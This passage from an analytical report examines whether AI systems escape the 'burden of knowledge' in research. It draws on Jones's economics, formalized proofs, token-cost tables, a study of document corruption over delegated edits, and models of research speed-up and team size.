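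On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a shorter proof of the same theorems, about 76,000 lines long, which passed Rubinstein's checks. Even with Lean's existing library to build on, 76,000 lines is hardly enough to formalize 50 years of number theory, so the argument probably depends on a narrower set of results than the first reactions implied.

The proof is still the clearest case of integration in this report. The conclusion is correct, it depends on results from several branches of mathematics, and nobody had stated how to reach it, so there was no argument to look up. The code also can't depend on a faulty citation, because its theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it has to prove every published result it uses.

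It is less clear how much of the integration Claude did. Alpöge says the plan was to combine two very different ideas from a simplified setting, and that Claude took the lead after Alpöge steered the work to the right analogy. Quanta Magazine judges that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. By contrast, according to Torres, a single prompt was enough for OpenAI's models to produce most of the 377 results the company released in October. Those results also built on human work. The mathematician Tim Gowers observed that an earlier OpenAI disproof, of the unit distance conjecture in geometry, used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans".

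Mathematics is also unusually well suited to this sort of work. Published theorems rarely contradict one another, so Claude didn't have to weigh a large trial against a small one or work out why two laboratories disagreed. Lean could reject a bad step immediately, which lets a system try many connections and keep those that hold. Each theorem also includes its conditions, and Lean rejects any use that doesn't meet them. In the drug example, by contrast, the paper doesn't mention that the drug's effect stops at 60, and no program can detect the omission.

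## Do machine researchers face a burden of knowledge?

People seldom connect distant specialities because learning even one takes years. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2005), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that this problem grows as science advances, because every discovery adds to what newcomers must learn before making their own. He called this the burden of knowledge. Language models train on text from every field, so they may seem to have escaped it.

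### Breadth, depth and teams

In Jones's model, people who enter research decide how long to study and how much ground to cover. Suppose a field has four subfields that each take two years to learn, so one person can master the whole field in eight years. If every subfield becomes twice as deep, learning all four takes 16 years. A newcomer can study longer, learn less of the field, or do some of both, such as spending ten years on two and a half subfields. A project that draws on all four subfields would then need at least two such people.

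The model predicts that people will study for longer as time passes and, if the burden grows fast enough, will also specialise more and work more in teams. At any one moment, people in deeper fields should specialise more and work more in teams than people in shallower ones, but they should not have studied for longer, because they cope with the extra depth by learning a narrower part of the field. Jones found evidence consistent with all six predictions in records of individual inventors.

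*As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?* (Jones, 2010) brought together evidence on scientists as well. The table shows how fast the average age rose, in years per century. The patent figure comes from only 15 years of data.

| Group | Age at | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobel laureates | Highest degree | 4.1 |
| Nobel laureates | Prize-winning work | 5.8 |
| Great inventors | Breakthrough | 4.9 |
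| US patent holders | First patent | 6.6 |

About half of the rise in the age at which laureates and great inventors did their great work reflects an ageing population of scientists. The rest arose because people in their 20s and early 30s became much less likely to make a great discovery. Teams of authors and inventors grew by 15% to 20% a decade, with growth in 170 of 171 fields of science and engineering. Inventors working alone became less likely to change fields from one patent to the next, while teams changed fields as often as before.

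The growth of the literature gives a rough idea of how fast the burden grows. Journals published 941,000 articles in 2006, and the yearly number had been growing by 5.5%, which doubles it every 13 years. Someone who reads a fixed number of papers a year therefore reads a share of the new articles that shrinks by about 5% annually. One person spending an hour on each article from 2006 would need 470 working years.

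Research also takes more people than it used to. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that keeping up Moore's Law, the doubling of chip density every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The burden of knowledge is one possible cause.

### Objections to the thesis

Critics point out that new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of adding to it. Astronomers before Copernicus spent years learning epicycles, the extra loops that made an Earth-centred system fit the observations. Once Copernicus had put the Sun at the centre, nobody needed most of that learning to improve the theory. Jones and Weinberg found something similar in physics between 1900 and the late 1920s, while physicists were working out quantum mechanics. The ages at which future laureates finished their doctorates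 and did their great work fell, while in other fields they kept rising. So a scientific revolution can lighten the burden, but in physics both ages began to rise again once the new theory was established. Replacement is also rarer than the Copernican example suggests. Physics students still start with Newton, so relativity added to what they have to learn.

People can also use tools without learning everything that went into making them. A programmer can build a new product on a laptop without knowing how chips are made, and a biologist can use an electron microscope without being able to build one. Specialisation may therefore speed research up. But a finding that holds only under certain conditions is harder to use than a microscope. The drug study misleads a doctor who doesn't know the age study. Tools also haven't removed the need for large teams. In *AI in Research & Development*, a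 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) gave the example of jet engines, whose design and manufacture draw on 30 PhD disciplines.

The critics who blame institutions are harder to answer. If funders prefer established researchers and cautious projects, and universities keep adding hurdles to a career, researchers will be older and teams larger even if knowledge is no harder to master. Some evidence suggests that institutions are not the full explanation. Teams grew in all 36 fields of patenting, where academic hiring and grant panels matter less, and the age at first patent rises just as fast when Jones compares inventors in the same field and the same type of organisation. The two world wars also interrupted the training of many young scientists, who then finished their degrees and made their great discoveries unusually late. This shows that training time affects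 when people make discoveries, but not why training has become longer.

AI research shows similar trends. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, an online analysis of about 6,600 papers from 1983 to 2023, found that both the number of authors and the number of references per paper had risen. A commenter objected that students now have to publish more papers and so join more projects, which would produce the same pattern. The analysis also concludes that the burden would not slow down an artificial general intelligence, because it "could instantaneously read all relevant publications". Whether that is right depends on which of the difficulties human researchers face also apply to machines.

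### Training once and copying the result

Every new scientist starts from nothing and has to be educated separately. A developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as the hardware allows, all with the same knowledge. Training costs more as the literature grows, but all the users share that cost.

In the 2026 talk, Jones quoted Einstein's 1932 remark that "the assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited", and contrasted this with models that have read all the text available. Hill and colleagues, including Jones, found in 2025 that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact their papers and patents have, and that this drop was steeper in the 2010s than in the 1970s. A model has no field of its own to leave, but Igoe and colleagues found that it may still judge hypotheses less well in a field it wasn't trained on.

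The copied knowledge stops at the knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff as 30 April 2026, seven months before the start of December. If the literature still grows by 5.5% a year, about 3% of all papers ever published have appeared since the cutoff. In a field of 5,000 papers, that is about 150 papers, or 1.5 million tokens. Astra accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input at a time, so it would need two sessions to read them. It would also have to reread many of the older papers, because the weights hold well-known facts much more reliably than a result that appeared in one specialised paper.

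### The price of rereading a field

The table gives the cost of processing a field of 5,000 papers, or 50 million tokens, once with each of three current models, excluding output. The last column uses the lower price that developers charge for recently processed text that is still cached.

| Model | Price per million tokens | First reading | Rereading from the cache |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $100 | $10 |
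| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $400 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $500 | $50 |

These are list prices from OpenAI and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A person who spent an hour on each of the 5,000 papers would need two and a half years of full-time work. At $50 an hour, that would cost $250,000, as much as 625 first readings by Claude Fable 5.2.

But after two and a half years the person remembers much of the field, if imperfectly, and can take on another question without starting again. The model begins every question with an empty context window. It could save notes from its first reading, but they would leave out whatever seemed unimportant at the time, and the next question may depend on it. For a laboratory that asks a few dozen questions a year, the model would still be far cheaper.

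The cost also grows with the literature. At constant prices, one pass over a field costs 5.5% more each year. Comparing every paper with every other costs 11% more, because the number of pairs grows about twice as fast as the number of papers. For 5,000 papers, that comparison would now cost about $10,000 with GPT-6 Sol and $50,000 with Astra. So far, prices have fallen fast enough to offset this growth. Anthropic cut its price from $10 to $8 between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which offsets about four years of growth for a single pass and two years for comparing all pairs.

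Even at these prices, reading everything for every question is too expensive. OpenScholar's store of passages holds roughly 80 billion tokens, and one pass over it with GPT-6 Sol would cost $160,000. A system can read all the relevant publications cheaply only if it first identifies them, and the agents tested in ScholarCatalyst often didn't identify them.

### Dividing a field among agents

An agent with a window of 922,000 tokens has a choice much like the one in Jones's model. It can read 92 papers in full, or 1,000-token summaries of about 900 papers. Reading 5,000 papers in full takes 55 agents, each of which is a specialist for one task.

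These specialists have advantages over human ones. They share the same training, so an agent that reads trial reports also has the basic vocabulary of one that reads laboratory studies. The system can also divide the papers differently for the next question, whereas a person who has spent ten years on one part of a field can't easily switch to another. But the system has to divide the papers before it has found which ones belong together, so it may give the drug study and the age study to different agents. And because of their shared training, 55 copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, whereas two human specialists may notice each other's errors because they learned different things.

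### Losses at each hand-over

Human teams lose information when one person passes work to another, and so do models. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this over long chains of delegated edits. They collected real documents, including accounts, recipes, crystal structures and sheet music, from 52 occupations and wrote reversible editing tasks for them. In one, the model splits an organisation's ledger into a separate file for each spending category, then merges the files back into one in date order. Perfect edits would restore the original document, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing out the right answers.

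Each edit took place in a new session, where the model saw the current documents and the instruction but not the earlier edits. Ten pairs of tasks made a chain of 20 edits. The researchers ran 19 models, and the table shows the average similarity to the original, in percent, for five of them.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
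| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%. The score gives extra weight to small changes that matter. If a model changes 200 grams of butter to 800, the recipe's text hardly changes but its score falls sharply. Changing a dose or age threshold would damage a scientific summary in the same way.

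Losses slowed as the chains of edits grew longer. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had kept losing 3.2% with every pair of edits, it would have ended at 72%, but it ended at 81%. Short tests also did not predict the results of long ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, but Kimi ended at 64% and GPT-5 at 48%. Giving four of the models tools to read and write files and run code lowered their final scores by another 6 points on average, though the tools were basic and a better system might have improved the scores. When the document was Python code, 17 of the 19 models kept it almost intact.

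Laban and colleagues did not test people, who would also make mistakes over 20 edits. The models they tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones probably lose less. Agents that read a literature can go back to the original papers, which stay unchanged, but many of the errors in this experiment were silent, so an agent would have no reason to check the originals.

### Checking by people

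Someone has to check what the agents produce, and that person still faces the burden of knowledge. In the 2026 talk, Jones said that researchers most want a model's help outside their own field, where its mistakes are especially hard for them to spot. Jones also pointed out that 98% is an excellent exam score, but a rocket missing 2% of its parts will not fly.

Suppose agents read 5,000 papers and return one line about each. A person who checks one line in twenty, at ten minutes a line, needs about 42 hours. At $50 an hour that costs about $2,100, five times the price of having Claude Fable 5.2 read the papers. Checking every line takes 833 hours, a sixth of the time the person would need to read all the papers. Neither check would reveal a connection between two papers that all the agents had missed.

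A good checker needs years of training, and AI may reduce the number of people who get it. According to Brookings' *Borrowed expertise*, much of today's productivity gain comes from people who built their expertise before AI existed. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, worries that if junior researchers learn judgement by running experiments and writing code, a laboratory that gives those tasks to machines may stop producing people who can direct the machines. Mathematics avoids part of the problem because Lean can check its proofs.

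Machines also add to what everyone has to read. Fourie cites a 2026 *Nature* study by Hao and colleagues in which scientists who adopted AI published more papers. If that raised the growth of the literature from 5.5% to 11% a year, the literature would double in under seven years instead of 13. Some of the new papers are also faulty, as the audits of fabricated references showed. Ten papers written with the same model from the same sources may look like ten pieces of evidence when they amount to one. Both people and machines then have to spend more effort deciding what is worth reading.

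### How much faster research could go

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) argues that how much AI can speed up research depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how good it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks hold back progress. Jones treats progress as an average of productivity across tasks, with the weakest tasks counting most. For many fields, the evidence suggests something close to a harmonic mean. If half the tasks have a productivity of 1 and the other half become infinitely productive, the ordinary average is infinite but the harmonic mean is only 2.

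Suppose that machines of all kinds account for a third of research spending and that they become infinitely good at everything they already do. The whole budget can then go to the tasks that people perform, which get 1.5 times as much money as before. The machine tasks also stop holding progress back, which is worth another factor of 1.5. Research therefore goes 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, times as fast. Going further requires AI to take over tasks from people:

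maximum speed-up = 1 / (share of current human tasks left to people × 2/3)²

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over slightly more than half of what human researchers now do, however intelligent it is.

The same reasoning applies to reading the literature. If reading takes a tenth of a research budget and a machine does it perfectly for free, research goes 1 / 0.9², or 1.23, times as fast. If reading takes a fifth, the factor is 1.56. So even a machine with no burden of knowledge would speed up research only modestly if people still had to do everything else. The calculation may understate the gain, since someone who knew the whole literature would also choose better experiments, and Jones includes such creative choices only in a simple way.

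Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated how strongly tasks hold one another back by comparing research teams with different members across hundreds of fields. Teams that include machines may behave differently. Jones expects that a superintelligent machine could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software, where thinking is nearly all of the work, and the proofs of autumn 2026 fit that expectation. But drug development depends on experiments, which take as long as before.

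### Too much refined knowledge

Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, put the burden of knowledge into a model of economic growth. In their model, AI condenses the stock of existing knowledge into a smaller amount of "refined" knowledge, and people then use that to have new ideas. More refined knowledge gives people more to combine, but it also gives them more to take in:

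research productivity = F × exp(a × ln x − b × (ln x)²)

Here x is the amount of refined knowledge compared with some reference level, F sets the scale, a measures how much extra knowledge helps, and b measures how much it burdens the brain. With F = 1, a = 1 and b = 0.5, values chosen only to show the shape, the results are:

| Refined knowledge | Research productivity |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 |
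| 2.7 | 1.65 |
| 7.4 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.22 |

Productivity peaks at 2.7 and then falls, because people have more material than they can absorb. Beyond the peak, faster progress in AI helps by condensing the material further. It also helps when refined knowledge is very scarce. But in a range somewhat below the peak, which Mi and colleagues call the AI trap, people would benefit from more refined knowledge and faster AI progress leaves them with less. Each researcher becomes less productive, although the economy still grows faster in the long run. As an example of an idea that could be lost, they cite the grooves that engineers cut into space shuttle runways. Road builders later copied the grooves to give tyres a better grip, but a specialised AI tool might have discarded the idea as irrelevant to roads.

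That is the same kind of loss as when a summary drops the condition about age. But the model is purely theoretical, and it assumes that only human brains have new ideas. Alpöge's account of how Claude found key steps in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes that assumption hard to defend, at least in mathematics. If machines can also do the combining, the limit on how much a brain can absorb matters mainly to the people who check the results.

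### Evidence that could settle the question

The best argument that machines escape the burden of knowledge is that most of their limits are easing. A developer can cut the price of reading by 20% in a single release, as Anthropic did, whereas nobody can make a human brain take in papers 20% faster from one year to the next. Context windows are also growing, newer models lose less at each hand-over, and developers can retrain to move the knowledge cutoff forward. If these improvements outpace the growth of the literature, each year a machine can cover more of a field for the same money, while a person covers less.

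The best argument that the burden only shifts from reading to selecting and checking is that some difficulties remain even as tokens get cheaper. An agent may not think to look for the exception that matters. The number of possible connections between papers grows faster than the number of papers, and most of those connections are worthless. People still spend years learning enough to judge the results, and they have more results to judge as papers become easier to write.

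Team size may seem the obvious measure, and Jones expects teams to shrink as AI takes the place of some colleagues. But Fourie's model shows that teams could grow first. AI makes each project cheaper, so a laboratory takes on more of them, and for a while it needs more people for the tasks that AI can't do. With Fourie's benchmark values, in which an AI task costs a tenth of what a person's does, the sizes relative to a laboratory without AI are:

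| Share of tasks automated | Amount of research | People besides the leader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 93% | 93 | 6.5 |
| 98% | 209 | 4.2 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 |

Growing teams are therefore compatible with either view. Fourie followed 2,279 research leaders through 36,186 preprints and found no detectable effect of AI on team size by the end of 2025, when few researchers were using AI agents. Fourie predicts that teams will stop growing in algebra, number theory and theoretical computer science around 2027, or 2028 if adoption takes time. If researchers end up automating less than about 80% of the tasks AI could do, teams may never shrink.

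The other trends Jones measured would be more informative. If AI relieves people of the burden, solo inventors should change fields more often, the penalty for moving to a new field should shrink, and the age at first patent should fall, as physics laureates' ages did during the quantum revolution. Institutions could delay these changes, so failing to see them at first would prove little.

To test whether machines face the burden, researchers could ask an agent the same questions with 100, 1,000 and 5,000 papers from one field, repeat the test every year, and record the total cost of each correct answer, including the time experts spend checking it. Some questions should depend on papers published after the model's cutoff, and others on an exception reported in a single paper. If machines escape the burden, the total cost of a correct answer should keep falling even as the field grows. If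 the burden has shifted from reading to checking, reading will get cheaper each year while the hours of checking rise.
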